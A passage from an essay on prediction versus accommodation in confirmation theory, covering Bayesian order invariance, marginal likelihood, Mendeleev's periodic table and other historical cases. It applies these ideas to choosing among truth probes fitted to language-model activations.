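Forster uses Kepler to illustrate a limitation of cross-validation on individual data points. When there are very many observations, leaving one out hardly changes the best-fitting curve, so a Copernican scheme with enough circles could eventually score better than Kepler's ellipses. The score also doesn't reflect Kepler's third law, which says that the cube of a planet's average distance from the sun, divided by the square of its orbital period, is the same for every planet. Forster suggests leaving out a whole planet and using the others to predict its ratio.

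Similarly, the team could fit the probe to all the claims except those about medicine, then test it on the medical claims. This could expose a probe that relies on something peculiar to a few subjects. It would not expose candidate B if informed opinion also matches the truth on nearly all the medical claims. A and B also have the same number of parameters, so a penalty for complexity cannot distinguish them.

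Astronomers faced a similar problem after Copernicus. Tycho Brahe pointed out that one could keep all of Copernicus's circles but hold the earth still and let the sun move around it. Every planet would appear in the same place in the sky. Even if astronomers had left out each planet in turn and predicted its position perfectly, they would not have learned whether the earth moved. They needed observations that depended on the earth's motion, such as the small yearly shifts in the apparent positions of stars that James Bradley explained in 1729.

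## Does the order of the evidence matter to a Bayesian?

Bradley explained the shifts in the stars almost two centuries after Copernicus published his theory, but a Bayesian would have given them the same weight if astronomers had known about them from the start. Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them with Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply to odds. For two rival hypotheses and some data, it reads:

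posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds on one hypothesis against another before we take the data into account, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If the prior odds on H₁ against H₂ are 1 to 4, and H₁ makes the data 12 times as probable as H₂ does, the posterior odds are 12 to 4, or 3 to 1.

Suppose the data come in two parts, D1 and D2. The posterior odds after the first part become the prior odds for the second. The order makes no difference, because there are two ways to break up the probability of all the data and they give the same total:

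P(D1 and D2 | H) = P(D1 | H) × P(D2 | H and D1) = P(D2 | H) × P(D1 | H and D2)

Howson's *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1988) opens with the philosopher Carl Hempel's question about a real case. Johann Balmer examined the wavelengths of some lines in the hydrogen spectrum and found a formula that fit them. The formula also gave the wavelengths of other lines, which he didn't know about. Would those lines have confirmed the formula as strongly if Balmer had used them to find it? For someone who has the formula and all the lines, Bayes's theorem gives the formula the same probability whichever lines came first. This leaves open whether that person would learn anything more from how Balmer found the formula.

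### Equal fits cancel

Brahe's arrangement of the planets and Copernicus's gave the same apparent positions, so for each observed position the likelihood ratio between them was 1. Ten thousand such observations multiply to 1 as well. In general, if two fixed hypotheses make D1 equally probable, its terms cancel:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(D2 | H₁ and D1) / P(D2 | H₂ and D1)

The posterior odds depend only on the prior odds and the remaining data. New data can help us choose between the hypotheses because the hypotheses make different predictions about them. Known data that nobody has used can help just as much, provided the hypotheses' predictions about those data also differ.

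The cancellation requires the probes to assign equal probabilities, which is stricter than requiring them to get the same number of answers right. Suppose two probes label a true claim correctly, one with a score of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. If we treat the scores as probabilities, the claim favours the first probe by a factor of 1.5, and ten independent claims like it would favour the first probe by a factor of about 58.

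The team can combine uncertain reports in either order if it gives each report its own likelihood ratio. Order can seem to matter under Jeffrey's rule, which Dellsén used for doubtful data, because the rule moves a person directly to a new probability for the evidence. If one report leaves the team 90% sure that the drug trial failed and a later report leaves it 60% sure, it ends at 60%. Swapping the two figures would leave it at 90%. *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell, 2019) revisits Marc Lange's defence of the rule, that swapping the figures does not swap the experiences behind them. A report that lowers confidence from 90% to 60% is evidence against failure, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% is evidence for it, so they can't be the same report.

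### Keynes and Howson on prior probabilities

If order doesn't matter, we need another explanation for why predictions seem so impressive. Keynes, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. That reason and the data then both support their hypothesis, while a hypothesis made up to fit the data has only the data to support it. A pure guess gains nothing from having come first. People also cited the Nautical Almanac's daily predictions of positions in the sky as proof of the laws of dynamics. Keynes thought the proof lay in the great variety of cases the almanac covered, and that publishing the figures in advance added nothing.

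Howson gave this diagnosis a mathematical form. Let h be a hypothesis with an adjustable parameter a, and let h(a₀) be the version we get by setting a from the evidence e. Since h(a₀) implies h but not the other way round,

p(h(a₀)) ≤ p(h)

Let r be a rival that implies e without any adjustment, and suppose that h and r start out equally probable. Then r was at least as probable as h(a₀) before the evidence. Both imply e, so r is still at least as probable afterwards. These invented figures show how it works:

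| | Before e | After e |
|---|---|---|
| r, which implies e | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| h, with its parameter left open | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| h(a₀), the version of h that implies e | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Everything else, which rules e out | 0.60 | 0 |

The third row is part of the second, so it doesn't add to the total. The prior probability of e is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and dividing by it gives the right-hand column. The probability of h(a₀) rises to exactly the prior probability of h. Howson shows that this always happens when e has no bearing on h as a whole, and thinks it matches our intuitions about adjusted hypotheses. The result also agrees with Worrall's view that data used to set a parameter give the core no support.

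Howson measures support by the increase in probability, which is 0.60 for r and 0.15 for h(a₀). The increase for r is larger by a factor of 1/p(e), or 4. Hudson objected in 2006 that this advantage comes entirely from the priors. If r's prior had been 0.01, h(a₀) would have ended up five times as probable as r, and the same argument would have favoured accommodation. In his 2007 reply, Howson maintained that there is "a virtue in prediction per se", although a low prior probability can outweigh it.

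Hudson seems right about where the advantage comes from. In the table, r and h(a₀) both become four times as probable, and r gains more only because it started with a higher probability. Hudson also complains that the account gives extra support to whatever scientists already believe. Howson accepts that implausible hypotheses must sometimes get less support, since a hypothesis with no chance of being true shouldn't gain anything from a lucky prediction.

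### Ten tosses of a coin

Most hypotheses give their data only some probability, and then the cost of an adjustable parameter is easier to see. Suppose that ten tosses of a coin produce a particular sequence with eight heads and two tails. One hypothesis, stated in advance, is that the coin has a probability of heads of p = 0.8. It gives this sequence a probability of

0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067

The other hypothesis is a family. It says only that p is somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally plausible. Its probability for the sequence is the average over all those values:

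∫₀¹ p⁸(1 − p)² dp = 1/495 ≈ 0.0020

The likelihood ratio is about 3.3 in favour of the first hypothesis, even though the best member of the family, p = 0.8, fits equally well. The family does worse because some of its weight is on values such as 0.1 and 0.3, which make the sequence very improbable. For 80 heads in 100 tosses, the ratio would be about 10.

The tosses can still support the family. A fair coin gives the sequence a probability of 1/1,024, so the data favour the family over a fair coin by a factor of about 2, even though the same data would be used to estimate p.

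None of these calculations depends on timing. If the maker's specification gives 0.8, a person who finds it in a drawer after the tosses can still use 0.0067. Someone who reads 0.8 off the tosses must use 0.0020, because she would have chosen another value if the coin had landed differently. Her value was one of many that she considered equally plausible, so most of her prior probability was on other values.

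### A fit as a series of predictions

We can also calculate the family's probability one toss at a time. After h heads in n tosses, the family gives the next toss a probability of heads of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the eight heads come first, the family gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9, and then gives the two tails 1/10 and 2/11. These multiply to 1/495, as they would if the tails had come first. The hypothesis that p = 0.8 gives the first head a probability of 0.8, against the family's 0.5. After four heads, the family gives the next head a probability above 0.8, but this never makes up for its lower probabilities on the early tosses.

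This works for any Bayesian model. The probability that a model gives to all the data, once averaged over its parameters, is its marginal likelihood. By the chain rule of probability,

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor is a prediction of one data point from the points before it. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces this use of the formula back at least to the statistician A. P. Dawid. In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), Dawid named the approach "prequential", short for "predictive sequential". The approach evaluates a method by using it to make forecasts one step at a time and scoring them.

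Cross-validation also avoids using a data point to predict itself, but the leave-one-out version uses the first point to help predict the second and the second to help predict the first. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial, calls the resulting error "indirect substitution bias" and points out that sequential forecasting avoids it. As *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains, a sequential forecaster predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses the future to predict the past.

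*On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) proves that the log marginal likelihood is the sum of cross-validation scores, one for each number of points left out, from one to all n. Each score is the average log probability that the model gives to a left-out point, taken over every possible set of that size. So when a Bayesian fits a flexible model to known data, the marginal likelihood already counts how well the model would have predicted them, and the model needs no separate bonus for prediction.

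This protection depends on nobody having adjusted the prior to fit the data. Someone who sees eight heads in ten tosses and then says she always thought p was close to 0.8 can make the family look nearly as good as the point hypothesis. The adjustment doesn't show in the calculation, so an evaluator may want to know when she chose the prior.

A prior chosen in good faith can also lead the marginal likelihood to favour the wrong model. Fong and Holmes generated 100 points from a straight line with added noise and compared a constant, a straight line and a parabola. With a moderate prior on the coefficients, the marginal likelihood favoured the line over the constant by a factor of about 13. With a much vaguer prior, it favoured the constant by a factor of about 7 on the same data. The vague prior spread probability over very large slopes, so the straight-line model predicted the first few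 points very badly.

Their remedy is to train each model on some of the data, perhaps the first tenth, before scoring its predictions. With that change, the line scored best under every prior they tried. But the score no longer uses all the data as full Bayesian consistency requires, and someone has to choose how much to leave out.

### The problem of old evidence

In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out a difficulty for Bayesians who count evidence as support only if it raises a hypothesis's probability. When Einstein completed general relativity, astronomers were already sure of Mercury's extra motion. If evidence E has a probability of 1, then

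P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H)

and E cannot support H. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. It would mean that known but unused facts could never decide between two hypotheses.

One repair, proposed by the philosopher Daniel Garber in 1983, is to count as evidence Einstein's discovery that his theory implied Mercury's motion, rather than the motion itself. Probability theory normally gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it can't represent someone discovering one. Garber showed how to relax this requirement of logical omniscience without making a person's probabilities inconsistent.

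Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, objects that physicists, including Einstein, took the motion itself as the confirmation of general relativity. The discovery may have caused their confidence, but causes of confidence are not always evidence, since a drug could also make someone more confident in the theory without being evidence for it.

A second repair is to ask how probable E would have been for someone who didn't know it. Howson defended this approach in a book with Peter Urbach, but later concluded that subjective Bayesians can't use it. They take probabilities to be a person's actual degrees of belief, so they can't assign them as if they doubted something they know. It may also be impossible to separate E cleanly from everything else they know.

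Howson's later solution treats a probability as a relation between a hypothesis and a specified body of information, much as a conclusion follows or fails to follow from given premises. We can then leave Mercury's motion out of the information and work out what each theory implies about it. The calculation is the same as in the second repair, but the justification is different.

The philosopher Jan Sprenger also tried combining Garber's idea with the removal of the old evidence. In *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, Pregel (2023) objects that the physicists already knew about Mercury's motion when their confidence rose, so a calculation for people who didn't know about it cannot explain the rise. This objection is about the history of the physicists' beliefs, so someone who only wants to know how well the motion supports the theory can still use the calculation.

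How strongly the observation supports Einstein's theory depends on the rival. Howson treats classical gravitation as the only serious rival, and it made the observed 45 ± 5 seconds extremely improbable. But Le Verrier's unseen matter gave classical theory an adjustable parameter. Suppose, for illustration, that such matter could have added anything from 0 to 500 seconds with equal probability, and that 5 is the standard deviation of a normally distributed error. The observation then favours Einstein's 43 seconds by a factor of about 37, which is substantial but much smaller than the factor against classical theory without the unseen matter.

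The problem hardly arises for truth probes. A probe's score for a statement about last year's drug trial depends on w and the language model's activations, and the team's knowledge of the result doesn't change that score. So the team can compare the candidates' scores with the result as if it had just come out.

### When history is evidence

Order invariance concerns one person who ends up with the same total information by different routes. Two people who differ about how a hypothesis originated don't have the same information. Let O be what an evaluator learns about a hypothesis's history, and K everything else she knows. Once she has counted the data D, O contributes one more likelihood ratio:

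P(O | H₁, D and K) / P(O | H₂, D and K)

If she already knows everything she could learn from the history, this ratio is 1 and she should ignore the history. Otherwise she may learn something from it about a prior or a method. On Keynes's account, she learns that the author probably had grounds she hasn't seen. On Maher's, she learns something about the reliability of the author's method. She might also learn that the author tried a thousand hypotheses, which affects how surprising it is that one of them fits.

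This completes the answer to Hempel. If Balmer had used all the lines, the formula would have been the same and fitted equally well. Anyone who could judge from the formula itself how natural it is, and how easily someone could have found another that fitted, would learn nothing more from his notebooks.

The team cannot judge its 4,096 numbers in that way, so history matters more to it. Howson represented the coin-tossing subject who sees the results first as a device M(x) that takes in data x and outputs a prediction. A fitting procedure is literally such a device. For the reason given earlier for Mayo's criterion, a match with the trial's result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if the result was part of x, and favours truth over informed opinion if it was not.

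That seems to give the strong predictivist what she wants when both histories lead to exactly the same w. But the team has the code, so it can remove the trial's result, rerun the procedure and see whether it still gets w. If it does, the procedure didn't need the result, and the match is as good as a prediction made a month before the trial ended. A Bayesian who knows this has no reason to prefer either history. If the rerun produces a different vector that gets the trial wrong, the original match shows mainly that the procedure could fit one more label.

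### Where could priors over probes come from?

Since the terms for equally fitted data cancel, only the prior odds can favour one candidate over another until the team finds data on which the candidates' predictions differ. Howson shows why comparing likelihoods alone, without priors, fails. He uses a hypothesis that states the exact result of some coin tosses and adds that most of the moon is made of green cheese. It gives the result a probability of 1, so for ten tosses its likelihood is 1,024 times that of the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Only a low prior can prevent it from being preferred. A probe that has memorised its labels is a less obvious example of the same problem.

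Nobody has an established method for assigning priors to truth probes, but there are several possible starting points. The simplest is to give every candidate the same probability. With candidates A, B and C, truth then has a probability of 1/3. If the team divides informed opinion into what doctors, journalists and encyclopedia editors would say, that drops to 1/5, even though the language model hasn't changed. Howson mentions such paradoxes as a reason attempts at neutral priors have a bad reputation.

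Past results would be a better guide. If the same fitting procedure had usually found truth in models where researchers could check, the team could start with a prior close to its success rate there. But it is hard to decide which cases are similar. For example, Jayabahu's probes fitted on ally trials followed truth in some cases and the prescribed answer in others, depending on the model, the layer and the wording of the prompt.

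The team could consider what training would lead the language model to represent. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model gives one reason to expect a truth direction. But because truth and majority opinion coincided in its training data, the same argument also raises the probability of a direction for majority opinion. This reasoning justifies a substantial prior for both A and B, but it helps little in setting the odds between them.

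Simplicity is the traditional way to rank hypotheses before seeing data. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006), in *Bayes not Bust!*, make it precise with the principle of minimum message length. The message has two parts: the first states a theory, and the second encodes the data assuming the theory is true. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Encoding the ten coin tosses takes 10 bits if the theory is that the coin is fair, and about 7.2 bits if it is that p = 0.8. Stating that p = 0.8 therefore shortens the message only if it takes fewer than 2.8 extra bits.

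The length of the first part depends on the code, and choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior. The procedure for fitting a probe already includes a prior. In logistic regression, a penalty of λ|w|² gives the same w as putting a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ) on each weight and taking the most probable w given the data.

This prior depends on the units of the activations. In the earlier example of two directions, the penalty was 10,000 times as large for using the direction along which activations varied less. If the team first rescales the activations so that they vary equally along both, the penalties are equal and the procedure may return a different probe. Dowe and colleagues point out that picking the point with the highest posterior density always has this weakness, and they offer message length as a Bayesian method that avoids it. The team cannot use either approach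 to determine which vector tracks truth, because a short description of w does not specify what w measures.

Howson advises accepting vague priors where nothing justifies exact ones, and relying on evidence strong enough to make the differences between priors unimportant. Suppose one member of the team gives truth even odds against informed opinion and another gives it odds of 1 to 20. Familiar claims on which A and B agree will not change either member's odds, however many are tested. Data with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise the first member's probability for truth to 99.9% and the second's to 98%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 20, but they would choose the same probe.

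## Have scientists given predictions extra weight, and were they right to?

Mill would have agreed with the Bayesians that it makes no difference whether a theory or its evidence came first. He and Whewell disagreed about theories of unobservable things, such as waves in an invisible medium. Supporters pointed out that these theories fitted the observations, and critics replied that anyone can adjust a hypothesis until it fits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell and the astronomer John Herschel answered that some of the theories had also predicted phenomena nobody had yet observed. Mill, writing in 1843, found it strange that "scientific thinkers" should attach much importance to such predictions.

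Philosophers have since looked to the history of science to find out whether scientists are more impressed by predictions. They have studied the case of the periodic table most closely.

### Mendeleev's predictions

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev listed the sixty or so known elements in order of atomic weight and found that similar properties recurred at intervals. Lithium, sodium and potassium, for example, are all soft, reactive metals, and in the list as it then stood they were seven places apart. By starting a new row at each repetition, he could put similar elements in the same column. This worked only if he left some gaps, which he took to be undiscovered elements. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, compare three of his predicted atomic weights with the values chemists later found:

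| Element | Predicted in 1869 | Found | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 68 | 69.2 | 1875 |
| Scandium | 45 | 44.6 | 1879 |
| Germanium | 70 (72 by 1871) | 72 | 1886 |

Mendeleev said he estimated an element's atomic weight by averaging the weights of its four neighbours in the table. For selenium, whose weight was already known to be about 79, this gives (32 + 75 + 80 + 127.5)/4, or about 78.6. For gallium it gives 70.9, but he published a lower figure and did not explain the difference. He seems to have relied partly on judgment, whereas a physicist can usually derive a prediction from a precise theory.

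He also used the table to correct the accepted atomic weights of some known elements, including beryllium. Chemists later vaporized a beryllium compound, which let them determine beryllium's atomic weight without using the table, and the result supported his correction.

Some of Mendeleev's other predictions failed. He expected gallium to melt at a temperature between the melting points of aluminium (660°C) and indium (about 155°C), but it melts at 30°C. In 1879 he argued that this low melting point was to be expected, using reasoning he had never used before. The historian William Brock lists nine further elements that Mendeleev predicted, of which five exist and four do not. One of the four was "newtonium", which was supposed to make up the ether that carried light. Atomic weights rise by factors of 9.5, 2.15 and 1.56 from helium to argon to krypton to xenon. Mendeleev extrapolated backwards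 to a factor of 23.6 between newtonium and helium, which gave newtonium a weight of 4/23.6, or about 0.17. He worked as hard on this prediction as on the three famous ones.

### What convinced the chemists?

Peter Lipton wrote that "Sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions". As evidence, he and Maher cited the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882, after the discovery of gallium and scandium, two elements Mendeleev had predicted. But Scerri and Worrall point out that the citation praises the regularities among known elements and does not mention any new ones. Mendeleev also shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had devised essentially the same table but had not predicted any new elements.

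The historian Stephen Brush looked for better evidence in the chemical literature of 1871 to 1890. Of 244 textbooks from four countries, 76 mentioned the periodic law, and 43 of those mentioned its successful predictions. Of 197 journal articles that mentioned the law, 65 mentioned the predictions. Brush concluded that the law had attracted little attention before the discovery of gallium. He also concluded that many chemists gave more credit for predicting a new element than for fitting in a known one, but added: "But not thirty-one times as much!" Yet he ranked the pattern among known elements first among chemists' reasons for accepting the law, the corrected atomic weights second and the predictions of new elements third.

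These conclusions are compatible if each predicted element counted for more than each known one, but the known elements together counted for more than the predicted ones. Scerri and Worrall doubt that predicted elements counted for more even individually, since 33 of the 76 textbooks left the predictions out. But counting mentions in textbooks is weak evidence for either side. A textbook author might include gallium because it makes a good story, or omit it because students would not work with it.

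The case of argon is better evidence that chemists did not give predictions extra weight. No one had predicted the element. When Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay presented it to the Royal Society in 1895, it had an atomic weight of 39.9 and no place in the periodic table. Mendeleev suspected that it was a form of nitrogen. Chemists eventually added a new column for argon and similar gases, and Mendeleev called this a "glorious confirmation" of his law. Scerri and Worrall find that chemists generally regarded fitting argon into the table as a major success, no less important than the predictions.

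The column added to fit argon also had to place helium, krypton and xenon between the right neighbours, and it did, so adding it was not just a fudge. The column also suggested another gas with a weight of about 20, and Ramsay and Morris Travers found neon in 1898. Argon fitted less well than Scerri and Worrall suggest, because at 39.9 it is heavier than potassium (39.1), which comes after it. Mendeleev's 1904 table gives argon a weight of 38. Physicists later resolved such anomalies by ordering the elements by the number of protons in the nucleus.

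Barnes takes the opposite view, arguing that only Mendeleev's predictions could confirm, in the eyes of other scientists, the background beliefs that had led him to the periodic table. Barnes also took Scerri and Worrall to be defending predictivism in this case. Scerri replied in *Response to Barnes's critique of Scerri and Worrall* that they had meant to show that accommodation was about as important as prediction.

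It is doubtful that gallium deserved extra weight for being discovered after the table, whatever chemists thought at the time. Its discoverer, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, did not know of Mendeleev's prediction and could just as well have found it in 1868, before the table was published. Mendeleev arrived at the table without gallium, which shows that he didn't need it. This is like removing the drug trial's result from the fitting data and getting the same probe.

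Gallium and scandium may also not have clearly distinguished Mendeleev's scheme from older ones. In *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions*, Akeroyd (2010) presents evidence that Lecoq de Boisbaudran and Per Teodor Cleve, who worked on scandium, had anticipated the two elements using triads. Triads are groups of three similar elements in which the middle one's atomic weight is close to the average of the other two. If this older method gave the same predictions, the success of those predictions was little reason to prefer Mendeleev's scheme.

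### The white spot and the bending of starlight

Fresnel's wave theory of light predicts that when light from a small source falls on a round disc, there will be a bright spot at the centre of the disc's shadow. All points on the rim are equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves from the rim arrive there in step and reinforce each other. Siméon Denis Poisson, who favoured the rival theory that light consists of particles, derived this seemingly absurd prediction, and an experiment then confirmed it.

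Worrall's study found that scientists paid much more attention to the patterns produced by a straight edge, which were long known and which the particle theory had struggled to explain, than to the white spot. Schindler (2024), in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, observes that on Worrall's own description the old patterns seem to have counted for more than the white spot, although Worrall's view implies that they should have counted equally. Douglas and Magnus note that Giere reads the history differently. If Worrall is right about the reception, predictivists have a problem, because Fresnel had insisted from the start that his model must give the straight-edge pattern.

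The reception of general relativity also depended on the audience. In November 1919 British astronomers announced that their eclipse photographs supported Einstein's figure of 1.75 seconds of arc for the bending of starlight at the sun's edge. Syrjänen recounts that J. J. Thomson, president of the Royal Society, told the *New York Times* that he couldn't put the theory into words for the ordinary person, but that people could easily understand that Einstein had made a prediction and the eclipse had shown it to be correct.

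Brush's research on this case found no sign that physicists gave the bending of light extra weight because Einstein had predicted it. They also had good reason to value Mercury's motion at least as highly. Astronomers had tried for decades to explain it within Newton's theory and failed, whereas in 1919 hardly anyone had yet looked for another explanation of the bending. An old anomaly can be better evidence than a new discovery because scientists have had more time to try to explain it with rival theories.

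The physicist Yuval Ne'eman made a similar distinction between evidence and publicity. His "eightfold way", a scheme for classifying subatomic particles, predicted a particle called the omega-minus, which experimenters then found. Ne'eman thought the scheme would have been just as effective if they had found the particle before the scheme was proposed, but he thought people are in awe of a prophecy that comes true.

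### Asking scientists and the public

When asked directly, many scientists do say that they prefer predictions. Schindler asked 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science which is better evidence for a theory:

| | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena it correctly predicted | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Known phenomena it explains | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
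| They count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |

Schindler deliberately left open in the question whether anyone had adjusted the theory to explain the known phenomena, because one reason for preferring predictions is that nobody can have fudged a theory to fit them. The answers therefore don't show how many respondents would still prefer a prediction if they knew that nobody had adjusted the theory.

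Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, tested 101 members of the public with a story about two doctors. One doctor hears a patient's symptoms, diagnoses a disease called Ebrosis, and correctly predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 out of 20 routine tests will be positive. The other doctor sees both the symptoms and the test results before diagnosing a different disease, Morinus, without knowing the first diagnosis. Participants rated the probability of each disease and the reliability of each doctor from 0 to 100, and explained their answers. The predicting doctor came first in half the versions of the story.

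On average, participants rated the predicting doctor as more reliable (p = 0.003) and the predicted disease as more probable. The difference in probability ratings was statistically significant on one test (p = 0.019) but not on another (p = 0.068). The researchers classified participants' explanations of their probability ratings and found that 29 people favoured the prediction, 13 favoured the accommodation and 59 had no preference. Those who favoured the prediction often said that it showed expertise, which is close to Maher's argument. Those who favoured the accommodation mostly trusted a diagnosis based on known results, or suspected the predicting doctor of looking for confirmation.

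The two doctors named different diseases, so the experiment doesn't isolate the philosophers' question, which is whether it matters if the same hypothesis was proposed before or after the data were known. The first doctor also told participants that Ebrosis goes with those three results, but nobody told them the same about Morinus.

### When false theories predict well

The strongest claim for prediction is that it shows that a theory is at least approximately true. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. Later defenders of this no-miracles argument, such as Musgrave, restricted it to successful novel predictions, because it is unsurprising that a theory fits the data it was built to fit.

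The difficulty is that false assumptions have also led to successful predictions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites three cases:

- **Ptolemy's astronomy.** In his model, Mars is closest to the earth when it appears to move backwards, so it should look brightest then, and it does. Ptolemy set the sizes and speeds of his circles from the planet's positions, not its brightness, though brightness may have influenced the choice of this kind of model.
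- **Kepler's early cosmology.** In 1596 Kepler proposed that the sun pushes the planets around their orbits. He later inferred that the sun must rotate, and observations of sunspots soon confirmed this. But planets do not need anything to push them along.
- **The discovery of Neptune.** Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams assumed that the unseen planet was well over 35 times as far from the sun as the earth is. Neptune is about 30 times as far. An observer in Berlin still found it within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

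Realists reply that a success supports only the parts of a theory that were responsible for it. This reply works well for Neptune, where Newton's law of gravitation was mainly responsible for the success and the errors in the assumed distance, mass and orbit largely cancelled out over the relevant decades. It also works for Mars, because Ptolemy's epicycle in effect reproduces the earth's own motion around the sun, and so gets the changes in distance roughly right. Kepler's case is harder, because the false idea of a push led him to predict the sun's rotation.

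Astronomers could identify which parts of Ptolemy's theory were responsible for its successful predictions only after they had a better theory. In 1846, nobody could have learned from Neptune's discovery alone which of Le Verrier's assumptions to trust, and he later predicted another planet, Vulcan, that does not exist. The philosopher Gauvain Leconte therefore holds that predictive success justifies believing that some part of a theory is true, but does not show which part.

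Anyone who chooses a hypothesis for its successful predictions therefore needs to know how it made them and how many other predictions failed. Mendeleev's record looks almost perfect if we count gallium, scandium and germanium but leave out newtonium, an element he predicted that doesn't exist. A truth probe could similarly succeed several times by tracking something narrower than truth. If candidate A correctly labels five statements that a promising drug will fail, it may only tend to label predictions of failure as true. That tendency would produce correct labels for the five drugs that failed and a wrong one for the next drug that works.

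## Which facts are new to a probe on a language model?

It is easy to show that Mendeleev built his table without gallium, since nobody had found any. It is harder to show that a truth probe owes nothing to a particular fact. The team fits its probe to the activations of a model that somebody else trained earlier, so a fact could have influenced the result in at least five places:

- The model's training text may report the fact.
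- Developers usually go on to train a model on smaller sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning, and this can add facts too. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that false claims that researchers implanted by fine-tuning resembled genuine knowledge on standard truth probes, although more specialised probes could tell all but the most plausible ones from true statements.
- The team may include the fact in the claims it fits the probe to.
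- The team may use the fact to choose among finished probes. The researchers behind *LUMOS* (2026), for example, fitted a separate probe at every layer and selected the one with the best AUROC on questions held back from the fitting.
- The people who wrote the labels may have relied on what they already believed.

The table shows which of these uses each kind of fact avoids, assuming the team has kept the fact out of the fitting data. A new measurement here means one first made after the model's training ended, such as the first measurement of a remote lake's depth.

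| Place of use | Ordinary held-out fact | Obscure documented fact | New measurement | Event after the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | no | sometimes | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning | no | usually | yes | only if fine-tuning had also ended |
| Fitting the probe | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Choosing among probes | if nobody compared probes on it | if nobody compared probes on it | if the choice came first | if the choice came first |
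| Label writers' beliefs | no | partly | yes | yes |

An obscure fact separates candidate A from candidate B only if B tracks what informed people would say from memory. Few informed people know the length of a minor river offhand, but an informed person who wanted to be right would look it up, and so would anyone labeling a claim about it.

### Why human labels favour informed opinion

One of the test sets in *The Geometry of Truth* consists of statements that a language model generated and people labelled as true, false or neither. Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements on which the labellers agreed. One statement labelled true is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which a botanist would accept but a cook might not. Requiring agreement removes careless labels, but it also makes the labels a better record of common opinion. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot use their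 simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from common belief, or from what educated people believe.

More statements of the same kind would not solve this. The argument is an inference from how people come to label facts, not an experimental result:

1. A claim enters a collection of known facts only after people who know the subject have accepted an answer.
2. Its label therefore records what informed people said at the time.
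3. Candidate B matches that label whether or not it is correct, while candidate A matches it only when it is correct.
4. Held-out claims from the same source have labels of the same kind, so they can never favour A over B.

Candidate C, which tracks what reads as plausible, is much easier to rule out with known facts. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. A statement's truth and the probability of its text had a correlation of −0.63 in one set of negated statements about cities and −0.89 in another about Spanish words. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on sets like these. Negated statements still don't distinguish A from B.

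Labels for later events also come from people. When the drug trial fails, informed people read the report and say that the drug failed. But candidate B depends on how the language model represents informed opinion, and that representation stopped changing when training ended, so B's answer reflects people who had not seen the result. A and B can therefore disagree without the label automatically favouring B. A similar gap in time separates present labels from the opinions of past eras, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people believed in a past era was nearly perpendicular to a truth probe.

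### What a date can guarantee

Most philosophers think dates are irrelevant in themselves, since what matters is whether somebody used the data. For language models, though, dates are a practical way to establish whether a model was trained on an outcome. Checking directly would mean searching an enormous body of text that developers often keep private, but no search is needed if the outcome did not exist until training was over. The basic assumption of *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) is that a frozen model, with no search tools and no later fine-tuning, cannot have seen an outcome that came after its cutoff.

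A fact that dates from after the model's cutoff is new to the model, but so is a trial result that a company has kept secret since before the cutoff, if the team can be sure that nothing leaked. A result published after the cutoff but before the team picks its candidates is also new to the model, but it may still have influenced the team's choice.

The published cutoff is often a poor guide to when training really ended. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the quality of the answers suddenly dropped. Two of their results show how far the possible dates can diverge:

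| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff estimated from answers | Cutoff the model gave when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2024 | November 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

Other models' scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the drops may reflect different stages of training.

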